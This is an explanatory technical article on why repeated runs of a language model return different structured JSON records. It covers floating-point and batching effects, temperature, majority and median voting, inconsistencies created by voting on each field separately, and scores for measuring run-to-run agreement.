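# Run-to-run stability of structured language model outputs: majority voting, value consistency and explanation similarity

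## What is a structured output, and why does the same request return different ones?

A structured output is a language model's answer given as a set of named fields, like a filled-in form, instead of as prose. The program that sent the request looks up each field by its name. Most structured outputs use JSON, a plain-text format in which every field has a name and content. The developer can attach a schema, a machine-readable description that lists the fields and, where a field allows only certain entries, those entries. OpenAI's earlier JSON mode made valid JSON more likely but did not guarantee that the answer would fit a particular schema. In 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* announced that the company's models would reliably follow a developer's schema. According to OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guide, this feature prevents the model from omitting a required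 field or using an entry outside the permitted list.

A *run* is one complete execution of a request to a given model with given settings, so sending the same request five times makes five runs. Each run produces a *record*, which is the filled-in form. A *value*, or label, is an entry chosen from a field's fixed list of options, such as "moderate" in a severity field. An *explanation*, or rationale, is the free text in which the model gives a reason for the value.

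An invented example shows how these can come apart. Suppose that a chatbot told a patient to wait before seeking help, that someone filed a report of the incident, and that a language model has to rate its severity and add one sentence of explanation. The record from the first run might read `{"severity": "moderate", "explanation": "The patient needed hospital care after the chatbot advised waiting."}`. Five runs of the same request return the following:

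| Run | Severity | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | moderate | The patient needed hospital care after the chatbot advised waiting. |
| 2 | moderate | Following the bot's suggestion to delay, the man was admitted to a ward. |
| 3 | moderate | The patient needed no hospital care after the chatbot advised waiting. |
| 4 | moderate | The report names one victim and no lasting injury. |
| 5 | severe | The patient needed hospital care after the chatbot advised waiting. |

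*(Invented example.)*

Four of the five runs rate the severity "moderate", so someone who looks only at that column will probably settle on that label. The explanations agree less than the labels do. Run 2 gives the same reason as run 1 in almost entirely different words, while run 3 contradicts run 1 despite having the same label. Run 4 gives an entirely different reason, and run 5 repeats run 1's exact sentence with a different label.

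### Who relies on such records

Researchers in many fields do content analysis, which means asking the same fixed questions about many documents and tabulating the answers. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) describes a test close to this, in which a DeepSeek model answered a 44-question documentation form about one research paper eight times. The task in the invented example comes from incident databases, which collect reports of harm and file each under a type and a severity. In model-graded evaluation, a model acts as the judge and labels text usually written by another model.

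Differences between runs matter more in compliance checking, because somebody may have to defend the record years later. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, studied records that a model prepares for an expert who must decide whether a device meets a regulatory requirement. The model received one requirement and public documents of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about blood glucose meters. It had to return a label (Satisfied, Not satisfied or Cannot determine), a comment of two or three sentences, and passages copied word for word from the documents as evidence. The expert makes the actual decision based on this record.

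### What counts as run-to-run variation

Two records about the same document can differ because someone reworded the prompt, the provider changed the model, or a different rater did the rating. Run-to-run variation is the difference that remains when the prompt, model and rater all stay the same.

Repeating the same request can change a model's output less than rewording it does. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) measured both effects for one judge model in an astronomy pilot, using kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance). Two exact repeats of the judge's configuration gave kappas between 0.90 and 0.95. Rewriting the prompt without changing its meaning lowered kappa to 0.68 for one field and 0.72 for the other. The experimenters then replaced the label names with neutral codes but kept the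 definitions, and kappa dropped to 0.57 and 0.55. The judge never used one of the codes. Exact repeats correctly measured the judge's consistency on an identical request, but a team that relied on them alone would have thought the judge much steadier than it was.

Changes of model version are harder to see, since a provider can change the model behind a name. *PromptResponse* (2026) cites a finding by Chen and colleagues that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023. Smaller shifts may happen overnight. In Suzuki's measurements, Google's gemini-3.8-flash returned the same label for each prompt in all five runs on a given day. Between the first day and the second, however, one or two labels changed, depending on the access route, though the model identifier stayed the same. A customer cannot tell whether the provider had changed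 something, and five runs within an hour would not have revealed the difference.

Another rater, whether a person or a model, may read the same report and choose "severe" because they use a different threshold. Agreement between raters is separate from one model's agreement with itself, since a model can give the same answer on every run and still disagree with every human reader.

### Sampling and temperature

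The most familiar cause of run-to-run variation is deliberate. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, give the usual formula, which in slightly different letters is

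$$P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t/T}}{\sum_{s} e^{z_s/T}}$$

where $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and begins again with the longer text as its input.

To see what the temperature does, suppose that in the severity field "moderate" has a logit of 2, "severe" has a logit of 1, and the other options have negligible probability. At $T = 1$ the probabilities are about 73% and 27%. At $T = 0.5$ "moderate" rises to 88%, and at $T = 0.1$ it passes 99.99%. At $T = 1$, five independent runs all return "moderate" only about 21% of the time. The most likely result, at 38%, is four runs with "moderate" and one with "severe". The odd run in the invented example therefore needs no special explanation, because random draws from one unchanging distribution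 would routinely produce it.

A schema does not prevent this variation. Software that enforces a schema typically uses constrained decoding, which sets the probability of every token that would break the form to zero before each draw. If a severity field allows only "mild", "moderate" and "severe", the output is guaranteed to include one of those values, but the model still draws it according to its probabilities, so the value can change between runs. An explanation field leaves even more room for variation because almost any text is allowed.

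Outputs can differ between runs even when the task is mostly copying. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) describes a task in which models turned a prompt into a typed list of rules, conditions and similar items. Most of the items were already marked in the text, so for most models between 77% and 92% of the entries were transcription. The models still did not return the same set of items twice.

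Asking for a particular format can also change which answers a model gives. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment with 31 open prompts, such as a request to name a tree, in which the only change was an instruction to reply in a data format. Answers varied less when the prompt asked for JSON or XML, but not when it asked for YAML or CSV. Because the format was requested in the prompt and not enforced, this effect belongs with rewording. A team therefore cannot assume that stability measured on prose answers holds for its JSON records.

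### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee repetition

As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches 1. At $T = 0$ the software skips the draw and picks that token every time, which is called greedy decoding. In theory, the same request must then produce the same text. Atil and colleagues tested this with five models that were current in 2024, running each ten times on eight tasks at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. Accuracy differed by up to 15 percentage points between runs, and none of the models gave repeatable accuracy on all the tasks.

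The differences start with computer arithmetic. Computers store most numbers in floating point, with a limited number of significant digits, and round after each operation. With three significant digits, 1230 plus 23.4 comes out as 1250. Because of this rounding, the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Adding 0.1 to a huge number and then subtracting the huge number gives 0, but cancelling the huge numbers first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A model adds up very long lists of numbers at every step, so a different order of addition gives slightly different logits.

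*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, argued that unpredictable timing on the graphics processor (GPU) is not the main reason the order changes between identical requests. Timing is a common explanation because a GPU works on many parts of a calculation at once, and the parts finish in an unpredictable sequence. But a GPU that multiplies the same two matrices a thousand times returns the same result to the last bit each time, and a model producing a token hardly ever uses operations whose result depends on which part finishes first.

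What does vary is the batch, the group of requests from several users that a server processes together. Its size depends on traffic, and the GPU programs that carry out each operation, called kernels, adapt to that size. A large batch gives every core enough work, so each core can add up a whole row of numbers. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each row into pieces, has several cores sum a piece each, and then adds the partial sums. This changes how the numbers are grouped, and therefore how the sums are rounded. The server is deterministic, since the same batch always gives the same output, but users cannot see or control who else is sending requests, so the result looks random to them. According to the post, the same thing happens on servers without GPUs.

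A kernel is batch-invariant if it adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. Thinking Machines Lab wrote such kernels for the three operations in a model that involve long sums (normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention). LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports building on this approach in SGLang, a widely used serving engine.

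Rounding errors this small leave most tokens unchanged, but they can matter when candidates are almost equally probable. In *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, Messina and Scotta (2026) formalise this as a slight perturbation that the serving environment applies to the probabilities, which can change which token is most probable when several are close. They propose expressing the effect as a "background temperature", the temperature at which a perfectly stable system would vary as much as the real one does at a nominal 0.

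One changed token then alters what follows, because every later token depends on the text so far. Thinking Machines Lab tested this with Qwen3-235B, a large model whose parameters anyone can download. It requested 1,000 completions of "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature 0, each 1,000 tokens long, and got 80 distinct texts, the most frequent of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Most of the 80 versions must therefore have split off later. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 completions were the same.

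The first fork in that experiment was harmless because both continuations were true. Forks inside an explanation will often be harmless too, but in a severity field even the smallest fork changes the label. However, an explanation has many more places where runs can fork. Atil and colleagues found that runs agreed less when outputs were longer, both in the raw text and in the final answer.

Outputs can differ between runs while the totals stay nearly the same. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards Both Miss* (2026), a study of software that removes personal details from clinical notes, reports five trials of the same configuration at temperature 0. The number of false alarms ranged from 310 to 329, and precision, the share of flagged passages that were correct, was 0.844 with a standard deviation of 0.003. This is very little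 variation for a statistic over many notes, but it is less reassuring to anyone who needs the same output for a particular note each time.

### Turning batch invariance on and off

Suzuki applied the test to structured records. A server that handles one request at a time might be stable without special measures, so Suzuki used eight concurrent senders to send each of 70 prompts five times to the open-weight model Gemma 4 31B on a single GPU. With batch-invariant kernels on, each prompt's five outputs were identical and matched the outputs from requests sent one by one. With only the kernels switched off, the full output differed between runs on 58 of the 70 prompts, and the label differed on 5. Another open-weight model, Qwen3-32B, also showed no differences with the kernels on. With them off, its outputs differed on 50 of 57 prompts and its labels on 4.

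This is very direct evidence about the cause, because only one setting changed. But Suzuki has a conflict of interest as an employee of GFLOPS, which built and sells the deterministic assessment pipeline at the centre of the paper, and as the named inventor on a provisional patent application for it. Nobody outside the company has yet reproduced the pipeline's results, and Suzuki added the concurrency test while the study was under way. However, the test used open-weight models and a publicly available serving engine, vLLM, so others can repeat it, and its result agrees with what Thinking Machines Lab had found a year earlier. Atil and colleagues had also found that a small Llama model gave identical outputs across runs on their own GPUs when they left out the usual serving optimisations.

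Batch invariance made the concurrent job 18% slower in Suzuki's test. In an early trial by Thinking Machines Lab, which had not put much work into speed, a job that took 26 seconds in the ordinary mode took 42 with batch invariance.

It also doesn't cover everything that can affect the order of a sum. When Suzuki moved the whole pipeline to a different GPU model, 34 of 776 labels changed, though a second machine with the new model reproduced those results exactly. Variation could also return when the engine was set to process only a small amount of prompt text per step and several long prompts had to share that amount. For an identical record, "the same settings" in the definition of a run must therefore include the hardware and the engine configuration, which customers of commercial services usually don't know.

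### Commercial models

Many current commercial models do not let the user set temperature 0. Suzuki sent the same 70 prompts to fourteen commercial deployments (a deployment is one model reached through one access route). Eight of them rejected temperature 0 and ran at their default sampling. Four more, all from Google, accepted the setting but ignored it. The remaining two were the same older model, claude-haiku-4-5, reached through different routes. At temperature 0, it changed its label on 4 of the 70 prompts through Anthropic's own interface and on none through Amazon's, which again suggests that stability depends on how a provider serves a model as well as on the model itself.

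The providers' own documents support this. Anthropic's *Migration guide* states that any temperature other than the default causes an error from Claude Opus 4.7 onward, and that on earlier models temperature 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs". Google ignores the parameter from Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite onward and plans to return an error in later generations. It advises developers who want more determinism to write explicit rules into the instructions, and its *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* tells them to delete the parameter. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment with a graduate economics exam, notes that OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 models do not support the temperature parameter either and that DeepSeek's reasoning model ignores it. Two requests to that DeepSeek model, nominally at temperature 0, returned the same correct answer with derivations that differed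 token by token. With such models, repeated runs are subject to ordinary random sampling as well as any effects of batching, and an outsider cannot separate the two.

Many of these models also write out their reasoning before they fill in the form. When Suzuki reduced this reasoning to the lowest setting on the eight deployments whose interfaces allow it, the number of prompts with a changed label rose in seven of them. For OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, it rose from 14 to 42 of 70 through one route and from 18 to 43 through the other. The eighth, gemini-3.8-flash through one of Google's two routes, had no label changes within a day at either setting. The increases are unexpected given *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark that describes reasoning models as the most affected by instability because an early divergence can grow over a long chain of thought.

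Some of gpt-6-luna's increase may be an artefact. On 53 of its 1,400 calls with reasoning turned off, the model reached the output limit without a usable answer, and Suzuki counted each of those as a difference in every field. The two sets of measurements were also taken up to ten days apart. Neither point explains the increases in deployments from three providers, including Anthropic's claude-haiku-5-5, which went from 13 prompts to 24 through Anthropic's interface. Perhaps differently worded chains of reasoning still tend to reach the same label, while a model that answers at once does not resolve any near-tie between labels that it started with. Suzuki measured the deployments only from outside and does not assign a cause.

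## How does a majority vote turn repeated runs into one value?

Users of commercial models usually cannot switch run-to-run variation off. The common response is to send the request several times and keep the value that comes back most often. For a single field, the procedure has five steps:

1. Send the same request $n$ times.
2. Parse each record, which means reading the JSON and taking out the content of the field.
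3. Normalise the values, so that "Moderate" and "moderate" count as the same entry.
4. Count how many runs returned each value.
5. Return the value with the highest count.

If $v_i$ is the normalised value from run $i$ and $V$ is the field's list of permitted values, the result is

$$\hat{v} = \arg\max_{v \in V} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}(v_i = v)$$

The term $\mathbb{1}(v_i = v)$ is 1 if run $i$ returned $v$ and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the number of votes for $v$, and arg max picks the value with the most votes. In the invented severity example, "moderate" gets four votes, "severe" gets one and "mild" gets none. The result is "moderate", and its modal share, the fraction of runs that returned the winning value, is 4/5, or 0.8.

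The winning value doesn't need more than half of the votes. If two of five runs return the same value and the other three all return different ones, the value returned twice wins with 40%. Dietrich and List (2026) therefore call this the plurality rule in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, a study of how groups can combine their members' judgments. People who work with language models mostly say "majority vote" whether or not the winner has more than half.

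The result is still random, since another five runs could produce a different winner, but it varies less than the result of a single run. With the probabilities used earlier, 73% for "moderate" and 27% for "severe", a vote of five runs returns "moderate" about 87% of the time.

### A method that discards the reasoning

The method comes from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022), which applied it to arithmetic and commonsense questions. It builds on chain-of-thought prompting, in which worked examples in the prompt lead the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. The usual practice was to generate one chain of reasoning by greedy decoding. Wang, Wei and colleagues instead sampled 40 chains per question, took the final answer from each (the text after "The answer is") and returned the most frequent one. They expected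 correct chains to agree on their answer more often than incorrect ones, even when the reasoning in them differs.

Majority voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. More recent gains are smaller. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that going from one sample to eight adds about 1.1 percentage points for reasoning models and 3.5 for others, partly because newer models leave fewer errors to correct. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) found that accuracy levels off early and sometimes falls at high sample counts. Stability can still be a reason to vote. In *Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models*, Nassar, Lin and colleagues (2025) added voting to a medical billing system because its outputs varied even with identical inputs.

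In the notation of Wang and colleagues, each output is a pair $(r_i, a_i)$ of a reasoning text and an answer. The probability of an answer is the sum over all the reasoning texts that could lead to it:

$$P(a) = \sum_{r} P(r, a)$$

Counting answers estimates this sum without comparing the texts. Voting leaves out the reasoning by design, and it also leaves out the explanation field of a structured record, so it stabilises the value but not the explanation. In the severity example, runs 1 and 3 give contradictory explanations but count as two equal votes for "moderate".

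Wang and colleagues tried giving more probable runs more weight in the vote. This scored 74.1% on GSM8K, slightly less than equal votes, because the model gave its different outputs similar probabilities after adjusting for length. Other weighting methods tried since then have also made little difference. In the tests of *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, weighted and plain votes gave the same answer in 98.5% of 65,576 comparisons.

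### Invalid values and ties

Some runs return no valid value because the output breaks off, lacks the field or contains an entry that is not on the list of permitted values. Suppose two runs return "moderate" and three are invalid. If the program drops the invalid runs, "moderate" wins with two votes out of two and looks unanimous. If it counts them as a separate category, "no valid value" wins by three to two. Either rule is defensible, but a modal share means little without the number of valid runs. If the schema permits an entry such as "Cannot determine", that entry is an answer and should count as a vote.

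The result can also depend on whether invalid values are removed before or after the vote. *Using reasoning LLMs to extract SDOH events from clinical notes* (2026) describes a system that looks for social determinants of health, such as employment or tobacco use. It runs the model three times for each category, keeps the most common response, and then removes events with a missing or invalid value. For example, the status "unknown" is invalid because the only options are "past", "current" and "none". If two runs return "unknown" and one returns "current", "unknown" wins the vote and the system then deletes the event. If the system checked validity first, "current" would be the only vote.

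An odd number of runs prevents ties only if the field has two options. With three or more, five runs can split two, two and one. Nassar and colleagues sort the results and take the first of the tied values, so 1, 2, 2, 2, 4, 4, 4 gives 2. This rule is repeatable, but it always favours the lower number, so three runs that return 1, 2 and 3 give 1. In their application the numbers stand for the complexity of a medical visit, and they warn that systematically coding visits too low costs the provider revenue and understates its workload. Breaking ties at random would remove the bias, but the same five records could then give different labels, which is the variation the vote was meant to reduce. Where a person is available to review the case, it seems better to return no value and flag the tie.

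### Ordered scales

If the options have a natural order, such as "mild", "moderate" and "severe", the program can take the median instead of the most frequent value (the mode). It sorts the values from all runs and picks the middle one. Dietrich and List point out that, for an odd number of votes, the median is the only value that one majority considers not too high and another considers not too low. A single stray run cannot move the median far. An average also requires meaningful distances between the options, so the program would first have to assign numbers to "mild" and "severe".

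Niimi (2025), in *A Simple Ensemble Strategy for LLM Inference*, chose the median over a majority vote because votes can tie. Niimi ran Llama-3-8B, a fairly small open-weight model, on 1,000 Yelp restaurant reviews to predict the star rating, from 1 to 5, that each reviewer had given. The model ran five times per review with different random seeds, and Niimi took the median of the valid predictions. Niimi then compared these medians with single runs of the same model and of a model almost nine times larger.

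| Model | Runs | Accuracy | Typical error (RMSE, in stars) | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | 0.749 | 0.562 | 5.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5, median | 0.778 | 0.424 | 27.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1 | 0.779 | 0.521 | 64.9 |

RMSE, the root mean square error, penalises large misses more than small ones. The five runs matched the larger model's accuracy in less than half the time and had a lower RMSE. Niimi did not compare the median with the mode, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from this choice. Niimi also did not test whether a second set of five seeds would return the same ratings, despite promising more stable classification in the paper's subtitle.

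The median can hide disagreement between runs. If two runs return "mild", one returns "moderate" and two return "severe", the median is "moderate", which only one run chose. The other four are evenly split, perhaps because the report supports two readings. The median also can't take "Cannot determine" into account, because that answer has no place on the scale.

### Fields that allow several labels

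When a field can hold several labels, the usual approach is to vote on each label separately and keep those that enough runs returned, so the result depends heavily on the threshold. In *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions*, Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts (2025) used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to identify ten patterns of biased thinking in 2,530 texts from people seeking psychological advice. They ran each setup five times and required a label to appear in at least four runs instead of three.

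In one of their examples, GPT-4 returned "Personalization" in all five runs, "Emotional Reasoning" in three and "Fortune Telling" in two. With another prompt and a lower temperature, "Fortune Telling" appeared three times and "Emotional Reasoning" twice for the same text. A simple majority would therefore have added "Emotional Reasoning" in the first setup and "Fortune Telling" in the second, while the stricter threshold keeps only "Personalization" in both.

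The stricter rule leaves more texts without a clear result. Sharma and colleagues marked these as ambiguous and removed them from their later experiments. That left 2,369 texts for GPT-4 at the lower of two temperatures and 1,888 for GPT-4o at the higher one, a loss of a quarter. They grouped labels that the models made up into a category called "Others".

### Counting in code or asking a model

To count votes, a program must recognise when two values are equal. This is easy when a field has a fixed list of values, but harder for names and free text, because a program that compares strings treats "NYC" and "New York City" as different answers. Clay, Jiménez-Ruiz and Madhyastha (2025) ran into this problem in *Noise or Nuance*, where they used a small model to fill gaps in a database of facts. They compared a Python counter with asking the model, in a second request, to find the consensus.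 The model's consensus scored higher, with an F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.205 against 0.147.

However, the model did more than count. Recall, the share of correct answers found, rose from 0.310 to 0.341 after the consensus step. A step that only removes answers cannot raise recall, and Clay and colleagues suspect that the model added new ones. This is a serious defect for a record that someone may have to defend later, because the winning value may be one that no run returned.

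*Sherlock* (2025) compares having a model write a new consensus answer with having it select an existing one. With a model specialised in judging, selection scored 71.4% on a set of tool-use tasks and writing scored 39.7%. A general-purpose model wrote better consensus answers on these tasks, so some of the gap comes from the specialisation. However, *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples* (2025) found that a model's selection can depend on the order of the candidates.

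*PoTRE* (2026) uses an exact string match for structured answers and a model as "consensus judge" for long financial answers. It sets the judge's temperature to 0 to make the selection deterministic, but that setting does not guarantee the same output every time. For values from a fixed list, counting in code is the better choice because it always gives the same result for the same records and anyone can check it.

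### Voting on one field at a time

Most records have more than one field, so a system can vote on each field separately. The billing system of Nassar and colleagues does this. US physicians bill a visit under a code that depends partly on how complex the medical decisions were. The model rates three elements: the patient's problems, the data reviewed and the risk of the treatment. The system runs the model three times at temperature 0 and takes a majority vote on each element. It then passes the three winning ratings to a decision tree written in ordinary code, which computes the overall level and the billing code. A visit reaches a given level if at least two of the three elements do.

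Three runs improved the accuracy of the final code by 1.2% over a single run and tripled the cost. Five runs improved it by 3.1% and cost more than four times as much as a single run. The test set had only 99 visits, so these gains amount to roughly one and three more visits coded correctly.

Even in this well-designed system, the result can depend on whether the vote comes before or after the computation. Suppose the first run rates the three elements moderate, moderate and low, the second rates them moderate, low and moderate, and the third rates all of them low. The decision tree computes a moderate visit from two of the three runs, so a vote on the computed levels gives moderate. Voting on each element first gives moderate, low and low, from which the tree computes a low visit.

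The consequences are worse if the model fills in the dependent field itself. Take an invented incident form with three fields. By definition, a case counts as an incident exactly when harm occurred and AI caused it, so the third field must be "yes" if both others are and "no" otherwise. Three runs return the following:

| | Harm occurred | AI caused it | Counts as an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | yes | yes | yes |
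| Run 2 | yes | no | no |
| Run 3 | no | yes | no |
| Vote on each field | yes | yes | no |

*(Invented example.)*

Every run is consistent with the definition, and every winning value has two votes out of three. But in the resulting record, AI caused harm and this was not an incident. No run returned this combination, so no run's explanation can fit it.

### The discursive dilemma

This is a known problem in the theory of group decisions. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, illustrate it with an example from earlier legal scholarship, in which three judges decide whether a defendant is liable. The defendant is liable if a valid contract existed and the defendant broke it. One judge accepts only the first condition, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts both. As in the incident form, a majority accepts each condition, but a majority also finds the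 defendant not liable. List and Pettit call the general problem the discursive dilemma.

A majority vote on each field can produce a record that contradicts itself because the majorities for different fields can consist of different runs. Any two majorities share at least one run, so two values that each have more than half of the votes must appear together in some run's record. Three majorities need not share a run. This agrees with a condition in *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) that majority votes on yes-or-no questions can contradict each other only if some set of three or more answers is inconsistent as a whole but becomes consistent when any one of them is removed. "Harm occurred", "AI caused it" and "not an incident" form such a set.

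Voting on language-model outputs carries a further risk: because a plurality is enough to win, even two fields can produce a contradiction. For example, a form might ask whether harm occurred and how severe it was, with the rule that severity must be "none" exactly when there was no harm. Two runs return no harm with severity "none". Three runs return harm, but one calls it mild, one moderate and one severe. Harm "yes" wins by three to two, while severity "none" wins with two votes against one for each alternative.

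A stricter threshold can help keep the combined result consistent with rules that link fields. Suppose a rule links three fields and each winning value has more than two thirds of the votes. Fewer than a third of the runs then differ from the winner on any one field, so at least one run must contain all three winners. If that run satisfies the rule, so does the result. In the incident example, each winner has exactly two thirds of the votes, just short of what is needed. Requiring four runs out of five to agree gives the same protection for any rule that links up to four fields, but it leaves some fields without a winner.

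More runs don't necessarily help. If a model returns each of the three incident records a third of the time, a larger sample only makes the contradictory result more certain.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and Consistent Graph Model Generation from Text with Large Language Models*, measured how often this happens with outputs more complicated than an ordinary form. They asked four models, including GPT-4o, to turn descriptions into flowcharts and lists of terms into taxonomies. Each kind of output had to satisfy certain rules, such as a flowchart having a single starting point. They sampled ten outputs per case and kept the connections that most of them contained. For GPT-4o, 96.6% of flowcharts from a single run satisfied all the rules, compared with 71.5% after the vote. The share also fell for the other three models, in one case from 94.5% to 51.2%. With taxonomies, it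 fell for three models and stayed the same for the fourth. In a further task, generating small programs, voting produced more that ran without an error but fewer that gave the right answer.

### Whole records, or premises first

List and Pettit proved that when the questions include two propositions and their conjunction, no procedure can accept every possible combination of consistent judgments, treat all voters alike, treat all questions alike and always return a complete and consistent set. At least one of these requirements must therefore be relaxed. A program that settles votes automatically must accept whatever records come back, and treating one run as special amounts to running the request only once. The requirement left to relax is that every field be decided separately and by the same rule.

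One remedy is to vote on whole records. The program treats the complete set of values as a single answer and returns the most frequent set, a procedure that Dietrich and List call the global plurality rule. The result is always a record that some run produced, so it satisfies the definitions if every run's record does. The program must leave the explanation out of the comparison, or almost every record will be unique. Even then, exact matches become rare as the number of fields grows. If each of five fields independently takes its usual value in 90% of runs, only 59% of runs return the usual value in all five. In the incident example, all three records differ, so the vote is a three-way tie.

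Another option is to vote on the premises and compute the rest. The program takes the votes on "harm occurred" and "AI caused it", gets "yes" for both, and derives "yes" for the third field. This result is always consistent with the definition, but in the example it contradicts two of the three runs. A vote on the premises can even contradict every voter. List and Pettit describe three workers who vote on giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each worker accepts two of the three conditions for doing so, and each rejects a different one. Every condition wins by two votes to one, so a vote on the premises approves the sacrifice, although all three workers oppose it.

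Chen and colleagues propose a third method, which searches all the combinations that satisfy the rules for the one with the most support in the runs. For yes-or-no fields that they treat as independent, support is the product of the vote shares. In the incident example, the forbidden record (yes, yes, no) would score 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or 8/27. Each of the three records that the runs returned scores 4/27, so this method ends in the same tie as a vote on whole records. On the larger outputs they designed it for, at least 96.6% of results satisfied all the rules for every model and task, and the flowcharts and taxonomies were better than with a single run or a simple vote.

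For a form like the one in the example, voting on the premises seems the best choice, because the definition specifies which fields are premises. Voting on whole records suits forms whose rules exclude certain combinations but don't define any field in terms of the others, if the form is short enough for records to match. A team that computes the third field can still ask the model to fill it in and use the answer as a check. If the computed value is "yes" and most runs returned "no", a person should read the report.

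## How is the consistency of values measured?

A majority vote returns the same value, such as "moderate", whether three out of five runs chose it or all five did. Measuring consistency therefore requires keeping the separate runs and scoring their agreement. Researchers use several scores, and the same runs can look very stable on one and rather unstable on another.

### Scores for a single item

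In the severity example, four runs returned "moderate" and one returned "severe". The number of runs is $n$, and the number that returned the value $v$ is $n_v$.

The modal share is $\max_v n_v / n$ in this notation, which is 0.8 here. It is the chance that a run picked at random from the five has the most common value.

Pairwise agreement is the fraction of all pairs of runs that have the same value:

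$$\frac{\sum_v n_v(n_v-1)}{n(n-1)} = \frac{4\cdot 3 + 1\cdot 0}{5\cdot 4} = 0.6$$

Five runs form ten pairs. The six pairs in which both runs returned "moderate" agree, and the four that include the run with a different value disagree, so the pairwise agreement is 60%. This score is closest to what a user sees when sending a request twice and comparing the results.

An item is unanimous if all runs return the same value for it. The item here is not unanimous. The unanimity rate is the fraction of items that are unanimous.

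Entropy expresses how hard it is to predict the value of a randomly picked run:

$$-\sum_v \frac{n_v}{n}\log_2\frac{n_v}{n} = 0.72 \text{ bits}$$

It is 0 if all runs agree, 1 bit if two values split the runs evenly, and 1.58 bits if three values do.

Song, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *CallNavi, A Challenge and Empirical Study on LLM Function Calling and Routing*, proposed another score, for models that translate a customer's request into calls to a company's software. Their Election Stability Score depends on the winner's lead over the runner-up. If the winner has $F_1$ of $N$ votes and the runner-up has $F_2$, the score is

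$$\frac{F_1 - F_2}{N - F_2}$$

For the severity example, it is (4 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.75. The table compares the scores for every possible split of five runs except the one where all five values differ.

| Votes | Modal share | Pairwise agreement | Entropy (bits) | Election stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 4, 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| 3, 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.97 | 0.33 |
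| 3, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.37 | 0.50 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.52 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.92 | 0.25 |

The scores rank the splits in different orders. A 3–2 split has higher pairwise agreement than a 3–1–1 split but lower election stability, because the runner-up has two votes instead of one. The modal share is the same for both. Election stability is therefore more useful for checking how clearly a value won the vote, while pairwise agreement is more useful for checking how often two runs give the same value.

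Song and colleagues ran each request five times through 15 models. Phi-3.5, a very small model, had the highest election stability, 0.909, although it produced valid JSON for only 0.4% of the questions and never got the parameters of a call right. GPT-4o scored 0.674. Song and colleagues also measured how many single-character edits separate the first output from each of the others, which gave a similarity of 0.637 for Phi-3.5 and 0.972 for GPT-4o. Outputs that are nearly always identical can't also differ this much, so the two scores were probably not computed on the same text. Perhaps the unusable outputs were all converted to the same empty result before the count, in which case Phi-3.5's high stability score came from repeated failure.

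### How the number of runs affects the scores

Adding runs lowers the unanimity rate even if the model does not change, because each run is another chance to disagree. With the probabilities used earlier, 73% for "moderate" and 27% for "severe", two runs agree 61% of the time. Three runs are unanimous 41% of the time, five runs 21% and ten runs 4%.

The modal share has the opposite problem of looking too good when runs are few. Suppose that two labels are equally likely, so that the true share of each is 0.5. Three runs must split either 3–0, which happens a quarter of the time, or 2–1. The expected modal share is

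$$\tfrac14 \cdot 1 + \tfrac34 \cdot \tfrac23 = 0.75$$

The expected share of the most common value is 0.69 with five runs and 0.62 with ten, still well above the true 0.5. Entropy also overstates consistency, with three runs giving 0.69 bits on average when the true value is 1. Pairwise agreement is unbiased. Its expected value in this example is 0.5 for any number of runs, so it is the best choice for comparing studies with different numbers of runs. A single estimate from three runs is still very imprecise.

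Studies that use unanimity should report the number of runs with it. Atil and colleagues include this number in the name of their measure, the total agreement rate (TAR@N), which is the percentage of questions on which all N runs match, whether or not the answer is correct. TARr@N compares the raw responses character by character, while TARa@N compares only the answers that a parser extracts from them, so "The answer is a)" and "a) is the answer" count as equal.

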